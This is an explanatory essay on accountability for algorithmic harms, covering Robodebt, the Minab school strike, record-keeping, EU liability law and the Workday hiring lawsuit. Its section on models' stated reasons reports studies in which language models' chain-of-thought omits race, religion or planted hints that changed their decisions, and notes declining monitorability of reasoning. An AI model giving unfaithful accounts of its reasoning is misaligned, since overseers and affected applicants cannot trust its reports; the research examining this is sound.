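The problem began at the input stage, with the decision to treat average income as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. In 2014, before the scheme started, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside stakeholders (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services identified legal problems with income averaging.

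The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and reported in 2017. The Ombudsman has legal powers to demand documents, but here relied on the departments to supply them on request. It never received the 2014 legal advice. Its report identified flaws in the scheme but did not call income averaging unlawful.

Louise Macleod, a former senior official in that office, later testified that the office would have publicly called on the government to scrap the scheme if it had seen the advice, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). She was speaking in hindsight, and the missing advice wasn't the only problem. The Canberra Times reports that a later Royal Commission criticised the acting Ombudsman for not getting outside legal advice. The Commission found that the 2017 report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

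An auditor of the algorithm could have caught many of the false debts by comparing a sample of them with people's payslips, which would have shown that the averages were often wrong. But the software would have passed an audit that only checked whether it followed its specification, because it was supposed to average people's income. No test of the software could have shown that government lawyers had doubted the method before the scheme began.

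In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and in 2020 the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with its victims, according to The New Daily (2023). The case dealt with the legality of the debts but left open what officials had known. The Royal Commission, which could compel documents and testimony, began in August 2022, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Its report, quoted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light".

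The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC reversed that decision in 2025, after its inspector criticised how it was made, and completed its report in March 2026. The *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. One ground was that she had left the 2014 legal advice out of the response to the Ombudsman's first request.

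So the missing document itself became evidence against someone, but only about nine years after the Ombudsman's report. AAP reports that the NACC made no recommendations. It also quotes a former minister, who responded that ministers had relied on their departments and that the departments' advice was wrong. That may be a fair account of what ministers received, but it also shows how a minister can blame officials, just as an employer can blame a software developer.

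### The unresolved case of the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to KEYT, Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

The US military was choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform built by Palantir. The system included Claude, Anthropic's language model. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore knows about the cause mainly from journalists, who often cite unnamed officials.

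Several reports blame old intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The database still listed the building as a naval facility, and nobody corrected the entry, although staff reviewed the building several times afterwards.

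Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had disregarded repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The platform used to develop targets reportedly displayed such warnings.

Reports disagree about the AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably due to human error rather than new technology. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. By September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) was reporting that the unreleased review had found that reliance on Palantir's system contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who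 work to prevent civilian harm. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

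Some of these accounts could be true at the same time. If the database listed the building as a naval facility, software could recommend it as a target while working as intended. Palantir could then truthfully deny a malfunction, and the military could still have relied too heavily on the recommendation. An audit comparing a sample of Maven's targets with recent satellite images might have found some outdated entries. To find out who was responsible, investigators would also need to know who received the alerts, who decided to go ahead anyway, and what the commander who approved the strike saw. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

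On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether AI had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Democratic senators called on the Pentagon in July to release its findings within a week. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the Democrats were in the minority and their letters could not compel a reply.

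KEYT reported that the investigators had submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the operation. An official told the outlet that the delay was due to a need for further examination, since the failures went back years and involved many layers. According to an October Bloomberg account relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the report had been almost finished for months, and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

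Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes might prevent a similar strike, but they don't give the families or the public an account of this one.

### Where the time went

| Case | Where the harm began | Who got the key evidence | From the harm to official public findings | Length of the main inquiry |
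|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Input | A board appointed by the space agencies | 45 days | About 5 weeks |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Input and outcome | A parliamentary committee and the data protection authority | More than 6 years | About 5 months |
| DUO | Input, and possibly staff choices | Reviewers commissioned by the ministry | More than 10 years | About 9 months |
| Robodebt | Input | A Royal Commission | 8 years | About 11 months |
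| Minab | Disputed | Pentagon investigators | No findings released after 9 months | Findings reportedly submitted within about 2 months |

In the three welfare and student-grant cases, most of the delay came before the main inquiry began. Once investigators had access to the evidence, they needed less than a year. Better records might have shortened their work, but wouldn't have made anyone start sooner. The Minab investigators also seem to have worked fairly quickly, and the long wait came after they submitted their findings.

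Missing records were not the main obstacle either. Palmen had written her memo, Australian government lawyers had put their doubts in writing, and an analyst had reportedly noted the changes at the Minab site. Each document either did not reach someone who could have stopped the harm or did not persuade that person to act. This pattern partly reflects which cases become famous, because inquiries would have less to find and journalists would have less to report where nobody wrote a warning down.

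Legal power to demand evidence mattered most when the organisation under investigation had something to hide. The Ariane board and the DUO reviewers could rely on cooperation because the bodies that commissioned them wanted an answer or had come under public pressure to find one. In Australia, the Royal Commission uncovered advice that the Ombudsman had missed. The Ombudsman already had powers of its own, so the two results differed partly because of how willing each body was to use its powers, which a record-keeping rule wouldn't have changed.

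Institutions bore most of the consequences, which included refunds, fines and a government's resignation. Individuals were much harder to hold responsible, even with thousands of pages of evidence. The NACC decided not to refer Mark Withnell, one of the six people in the Robodebt referrals, for prosecution, because reasonable doubt would remain about the extent of his involvement and his state of mind. A 2014 record of what he had been told about income averaging and what he had decided might have settled that doubt either way.

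## What does record-keeping cost, and when does it mislead?

Even if officials like Withnell had kept fuller records, investigators couldn't have relied on them without checking. People who expect an investigator to read their notes may write them differently, or rearrange their work to produce notes that look right. Records also take time to keep and contain information about staff and applicants that somebody could misuse.

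### How recording changes the work

In the 1990s Philip Agre, who studied the social effects of computing, used the term "capture" to describe how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies his idea to the records organisations keep so that they can answer to regulators, courts or their own managers.

Agre's process has five phases. Suppose the résumé employer wants to prove that recruiters review every rejection:

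1. Analysis: the employer breaks a review into units, such as opening a résumé, reading it and choosing a reason.
2. Articulation: it decides how the units fit together. For example, a recruiter must open the résumé before choosing a reason.
3. Imposition: it makes recruiters work in that order, through instructions or software that blocks any other order.
4. Instrumentation: the software records each step, and recruiters start adapting their work to it.
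5. Elaboration: the employer stores, audits and analyses the records, and may revise the procedure.

The software can record that a recruiter opened a résumé, but not that she read it. If she opens and closes 340 files in a few seconds each, the employer will have a record of 340 reviews. Chappidi and colleagues describe office workers who did something similar. When employers tracked attendance through entry cards, some staff tapped in briefly and left, a habit known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by counting only office visits of at least two hours.

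Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems.

| What respondents reported about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
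| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| It has to record information it would prefer not to | 16% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |

Organisations in the survey kept records mainly for their own purposes, so a new legal duty will often add to a system designed for another use, and can conflict with it. Some respondents worried about being legally required to keep personal data. Chappidi and colleagues add that different people often write a requirement, design the records and fill them in, and each may understand the requirement differently.

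Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. One wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Others described colleagues who became depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". An auditor would worry most about the respondent who described people changing information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

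These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, and most had five years' experience or less. Respondents described record-keeping in general rather than decision records, and the survey didn't measure whether the records had helped anyone hold an organisation to account. Only 9% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about other people affected by a system's outcomes, a group that would include rejected job applicants.

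### When documents stand in for compliance

Paperwork can also replace real compliance even when the records are accurate. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how US employers responded to civil rights law. Many adopted anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and courts came to treat these as signs of compliance without looking closely at whether they worked, so employers helped define what the law required of them. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, lists three factors that contribute to this "symbolic compliance": ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, such as the lawyers and compliance staff who interpret the law for a company.

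AI rules often involve all three. The EU's Digital Services Act left Facebook to decide what "frequently" means, and New York City's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio. Companies then rely on law firms and auditors to tell them how much is enough, which can lead to audit-washing.

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) applies Edelman's theory to privacy law, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell privacy products. Waldman argues that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" are mistaken for adherence to the law. Interviews can show how this happens but are weaker evidence of how often. And if the law sets no clear standard of protection, critics need their own before they can call a document empty.

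A careful liar can write the same sentence as an honest manager, so the best evidence about a record usually comes from outside it. Suppose the résumé developer has 12 release approvals on file, each with the words "risks considered and accepted". If nobody ever delayed a release or asked for another test, the approvals may have been a formality, although all 12 releases may also have been sound.

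The employer's entry for the higher cut-off is easier to check, because its prediction that interviews would fall from 432 to 260 could prove false. An investigator could compare the entry's date with the system's log and recalculate both figures from the scores. If emails from that week discussed the cut-off without mentioning interviews, she could reasonably ask whether somebody added the reason later. The log might also show that the recruiters' reviews produced 340 confirmations in 34 minutes, or one every six seconds.

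### Experiments on process and results

Even an honest record might not improve the decision it describes. Psychologists have tested whether people make better judgements when they have to justify how they reached them (process accountability) or when they answer only for the results (outcome accountability).

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked participants to judge other people's attitudes. Some had to explain how they made their judgements, while others were accountable for accuracy. Those who had to explain their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes other studies in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and made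 them less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review also found advantages, but noted cases where accountability made no difference or led to worse judgements.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to workplaces. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators favoured, so they had a reason to consider problems from several sides. Employees often do know, and may follow accepted practice even when it is flawed. The experimenters may also have shown more respect to people in the process groups by inviting them to an interview, while some outcome groups only received bonuses.

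Later laboratory results were mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgements on simple tasks, where each fact counts separately, but not on complex tasks, where the meaning of one fact depends on others. Hiring can be like this, since a career gap might matter for one job but not another. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit from having people justify their process.

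The largest test was a forecasting tournament that ran for ten months from August 2014. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Participants all received the same 90-minute forecasting training and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

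In the process group, half of each person's score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the person's written reasons. The outcome group's scores depended only on accuracy, and the hybrid group's scores weighted accuracy and process equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

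B = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 75% to the right answer of a yes-or-no question and 25% to the wrong one scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.

The people who had to account for their process did somewhat worse. The average forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the hybrid group and 0.330 for the process group (lower is better). If a forecaster gave the same probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question, 0.277 would correspond to about 63% and 0.330 to about 59%.

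But raters who read the process group's reasons and then updated their own forecasts gained more accuracy than those who read the outcome group's. Decision records should likewise inform investigators, courts and other readers, even if writing them didn't help the person who made the decision. Hybrid accountability kept much of the gain in accuracy and improved knowledge sharing compared with outcome accountability.

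Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system, and better guidelines might have helped the process group. Results are also harder to judge in hiring than in forecasting. A forecaster eventually learns whether North Korea tested a missile, but an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. To use results, an employer would have to rely on partial measures, such as impact ratios and the performance of the people it hired.

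### Can a model's stated reasons serve as a record?

Language models can produce reasons much faster than people. Many write out a series of reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer. If the résumé tool ran on such a model, the employer could store an explanation for every applicant at little cost.

An explanation like this is a useful record only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and convincing explanation can leave out what influenced the model.

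A record of a model's reasoning can mislead by omitting what influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, along with realistic details about the employer. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11% higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, changing the signal reversed the decision, but the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer that stored this reasoning would have had only neutral explanations on file, and would have had to compare matched résumés to find the bias.

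In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for such omissions, testing seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They looked for factors that significantly shifted a model's decisions but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an application mentioned a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Most of the shifts they found in hiring were between 3 and 5 points. They excluded many other factors because the models did cite them.

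Other researchers have planted an influence and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions, then added hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

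These rates depend heavily on the test. Earlier research found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young used more explicit hints and a broader test for an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A court therefore can't use any single percentage to decide how far to trust a model's reasons.

It also matters which text a company keeps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced by where the model mentioned it:

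| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the final answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A company that kept only the final answers would have lost any mention of the hint in more than half of these cases.

Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt models' explanations of themselves, and Karvonen and Marks may have observed it. With one set of company details, three models showed racial bias when they answered only yes or no, but no measurable bias when they had to reason first. The bias returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So if an employer asks a model for reasons only during an investigation, those reasons may explain a different decision from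 the one the model originally made.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared a model's descriptions of its own preferences with the preferences its choices revealed. The match rose to 0.83 during training, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in agents' beliefs did not consistently explain which actions they came to prefer. Those tests used simple grid worlds, so they may not reflect how agents behave in an office.

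An incomplete explanation can still contain valuable evidence. OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity behind the Hugging Face breach if the monitor had been running. But this evidence may be getting weaker. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

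For now, an investigator can treat a suspicious statement in a model's reasoning as a lead, but shouldn't treat a clean explanation as proof that nothing improper influenced the result.

### Costs to firms, staff and applicants

Logging can slow down systems that have to respond immediately, and it can produce large files. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. Logging software can also make systems less secure. In 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in log4j, a popular logging tool, that put many systems at risk.

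How much staff time record-keeping takes depends mostly on which decisions have to be recorded. If each of the five decision records in the résumé example took an hour to write, the two companies would spend five hours on them over 15 months. If a recruiter instead had to spend five minutes writing a reason for each of 340 rejections, the work would take about 28 hours, and many of the reasons would probably be copies of one another.

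Records can also intrude on the privacy of staff and applicants. Because organisations don't know what a regulator will want, they may collect too much at first, which conflicts with the data protection principle of keeping only what a purpose requires. But deleting data can make a system harder to check. To protect privacy, a UK police force using facial recognition deleted the images of people the system hadn't matched, which hindered later efforts to assess whether the system was fair.

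Companies also have commercial reasons to keep records private. Some of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents feared that a leak would help competitors. Davies and Bearman note that rival developers could train their own models on a system's raw reasoning, which may also contain dangerous information. These are good reasons to control who sees records, but not to avoid keeping them.

### Making records cheaper and harder to fake

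A proportionate law would require companies to keep full records only of decisions that affect many people, such as choosing a training target, releasing a system or setting a new cut-off. The law would have to name these decisions, because a company that decides for itself what is important could treat a cut-off as a routine setting.

Software can do some of the record-keeping, as in the ledger that Ojewale and colleagues propose. If it prompted for a reason whenever somebody changed the cut-off, answering would take a minute or two, and inventing the entry later would be harder. But software that tracks everything staff do becomes a surveillance tool.

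Limits on access can reduce that danger. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of these records for monitoring workers. Davies and Bearman would let qualified third parties, but not the public, see raw reasoning, much as the EU Court of Justice lets an authority or court examine a disputed trade secret. But an applicant then has to rely on someone else to examine the material.

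Whoever has access should compare a sample of the records with what people actually did. Suppose recruiters never opened 34 of the 340 applications they marked as reviewed. An inspector who checked a random 30 of the 340 against the log would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Finding recruiters who opened an application without reading it would take more work, such as checking how long they spent on it and interviewing them about particular applicants.

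Inspectors can test a model's stated reasons by changing its input. If the tool rejected someone for lacking management experience, they could add that experience to her résumé and see whether the tool still rejects her. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates a similar check. It splits an explanation into separate claims and tests uncertain ones by running the model on altered inputs.

The test needs a control, because any edit might change the result. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used quiz questions in which small open models rejected a possible answer, saying that its profile lacked some fact. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained that fact. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added either it or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the main comparison, adding the missing fact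 changed the model's choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence, but this result did not hold up in two further runs. An inspector would therefore need to rerun many applicants' résumés, rather than just one, to judge whether a tool's stated reasons are reliable.

Inspections should also be unannounced, because one survey respondent described people who changed their data for an audit and then changed it back.

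## Who answers when several companies took part, and what makes them answer?

A record that passes an inspection usually describes only one company's work. When several companies contributed to a rejection, each can keep honest records of its own part while nobody has an account of the whole.

### What each company knows and controls

Developers now build much of their software from services that other companies run. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how data passes from one company's system to the next, so that the result depends on every system involved.

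Suppose the résumé developer built its tool on a general-purpose language model rented from a model company, and trained the tool on employee performance ratings bought from a data supplier. Four companies then contributed to the rejection of the applicant who scored 68.

| Company | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | How it trained the language model | Which customers use the model to score job applicants |
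| Data supplier | Which firms' ratings it sells | What its customers train on them |
| Developer | The training target, tests and recommended cut-off | What the language model learned from, and which cut-off the employer uses |
| Employer | The cut-off, and whether anyone reads the résumés | Why a career gap lowers a score |

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along the chain, which may be only a step or two away. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds to a language model. Several companies can each add their own, and each sees only what it wrote. If the model company had told its model to treat missing information as a warning sign, the developer might never learn that this was lowering the scores of people with career gaps.

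A developer that notices a problem may also be unable to fix it or find out where it began. It depends heavily on the model company, which has many other customers and offers smaller ones a standard contract, so the developer has little power to demand information or changes.

Some risks arise only when a system's parts work together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one reason why the organisation using a system may not learn of a risk. Others include commercial confidentiality and suppliers not realising that they created the risk.

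Suppose the applicant's 11-point penalty has two sources. The language model takes off 5 points because it associates career gaps with unreliability. The performance ratings account for the other 6, because the managers who gave them marked people down after long leave. Without the model company's contribution she would have scored 73, and without the data supplier's, 74. The cut-off is 75, so each supplier can truthfully claim that the employer would have rejected her anyway.

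Researchers know little about how common such arrangements are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about which organisations supply which others as still relatively underdeveloped. Cobbe and colleagues argue that usually no single company controls a whole chain, but they don't conclude that courts and regulators should never hold one company to account. In data protection law, the EU Court of Justice has treated several organisations as responsible for the same chain of processing, including some that had no access to the personal data.

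### Four ways of being responsible

Both suppliers' excuses rely on a narrow test of causation, under which a company's contribution is a cause only if the result would have been different without it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a broader test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result.

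The model's 5-point penalty passes this test. Without either deduction, the applicant would have scored 79 and met the cut-off of 75. The penalty alone would have lowered the score to 74, enough to reject the applicant. The 6 points lost through the ratings would also have been enough on their own, so both suppliers helped to cause the rejection.

Causing a harm is only one of four kinds of responsibility that Porter and colleagues distinguish, building on H. L. A. Hart's work.

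| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | In the résumé example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributing to the result | All four companies contributed |
| Role | A task or duty that comes with the position | The developer should test the scores, and the employer should follow the instructions for use |
| Legal liability | In negligence, breaking a duty of care and thereby causing a harm that the duty covers | A supplier may owe applicants no such duty |
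| Moral | Causing the result, being able to choose otherwise and being able to foresee it; blame also requires falling short of a moral duty or standard | The head of recruitment had read the warning and could have kept the cut-off at 60 |

Porter and colleagues recommend choosing one event, tracing its causes, identifying who had which duties, and only then considering liability and blame. They hold that software can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, so an investigation can't end with the system.

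They also propose checks on whether a role was reasonable. It should be clear, suited to the context and achievable, and it shouldn't conflict with the person's other duties. If the employer made a recruiter responsible for checking all 340 rejections but gave her 34 minutes, blaming her alone would be unfair because she couldn't have done the job in that time.

The person nearest to a failure often takes the blame for a whole system, a pattern known as the "moral crumple zone". Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only person held criminally liable, although investigators had documented engineering failures at Uber. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object that nobody answered for the other failures.

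Legal claims can also concentrate on whoever is easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues analyse an invented ship collision in which a lawyer might pursue the companies responsible for dirty cameras because a fault in the AI navigation system would be much harder to trace. A rejected job applicant would probably sue the employer, since it may be the only company whose name she knows.

The framework doesn't calculate anyone's share of responsibility, and it depends on facts that the companies hold. Legislators and courts therefore use rules to decide in advance which company has which duties.

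### When a customer takes on the developer's duties

Article 25 of the EU AI Act transfers a developer's duties for a high-risk system to another company if that company puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently. The rule will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

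Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot instead of the résumé tool to rank applicants. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer takes on the developer's duties, including the technical documentation and tests. The employer would have to explain design choices made by a company it may never have spoken to.

Raising the cut-off on the résumé tool probably wouldn't have this effect. A substantial modification is a change that the developer didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A cut-off that customers can adjust is a planned feature, so the employer could argue that it remained a deployer.

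The original developer must cooperate with the company that takes over its duties, including by providing information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A model company could therefore exclude hiring in its terms, and an employer that ignored the exclusion would have the duties without the information needed to meet them. This gives employers a good reason not to use such systems for hiring, but it doesn't help applicants if employers do so anyway.

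The AI Act also requires the developer of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. The résumé developer could use this rule to get more information and access than the model company's standard contract offers. These provisions determine who answers to a regulator, but they don't give a rejected applicant compensation.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

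A current US lawsuit tests whether job applicants can hold a software vendor liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers that used Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday replied that employment discrimination law doesn't cover software vendors.

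The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of Mobley's case against Workday to continue. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a company can become an agent if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this kind of delegation by Workday's customers, because he claimed that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. Lin found no basis in the law for treating software differently from a person who does the same job.

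She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin also described a gap that the theory would fill. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. It appeared to Lin that nobody would be liable unless agents could be.

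Lin didn't find that Workday had discriminated, because at this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. She let Mobley's claims about the tool's effects continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group isn't the same as intending it to.

On Lin's reasoning, the résumé developer could be the employer's agent if the employer let the tool reject everyone below the cut-off. The developer would have a stronger defence if recruiters read every application and used the scores only to decide which to read first. The employer would remain liable in either case, since it can't escape its duties by delegating them. Applicants could therefore sue both companies under this theory, but it doesn't divide responsibility between them, whereas Colorado's new law requires courts to do so.

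In June 2026 Lin let another claim proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claim alleges that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday says its software looks only at job qualifications and doesn't make hiring decisions.

The main question in the case is now whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed a collective claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to end that collective claim and to refuse permission for wider class actions, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

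Many of Workday's arguments rely on the supply chain. The lawsuit concerns three features. Workday says two different companies built them using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says 112 of the employers in the applicants' declarations had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same results from both groups. If that is right, the software may not explain many of the rejections.

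Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Logs could help settle this, but applicants don't have them. According to Workday, the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data exchanged before trial didn't include it. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but those records may not contain the information applicants need.

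### Records as evidence in EU product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives records a more direct role in court. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If a state is late, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

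The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Suppose a skin-cancer detector misses a patient's tumour and she sues its maker. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The directive also makes the patient's case easier to prove:

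- The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.
- It must presume that a proven defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it must presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the patient shows that they are likely.

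The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. A signed test report might help it do so, while a missing one could support the patient's argument that the maker broke a safety rule. The penalty for withholding evidence applies only to evidence the maker has, so a company that never wrote down its reasons can't be penalized for failing to produce them. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer to keep fewer records, unless another law requires them.

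When several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. If the court awards her €90,000 against the detector's maker, the maker can then seek a contribution from the company that supplied a defective component. The two companies, rather than the patient, have to work out their shares, and decision records could help them. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer, but a hospital doesn't become a manufacturer just by using the detector.

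The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to certain property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability. A rejected applicant who lost a salary would therefore have no claim under the directive, even if she could prove that the résumé tool was defective.

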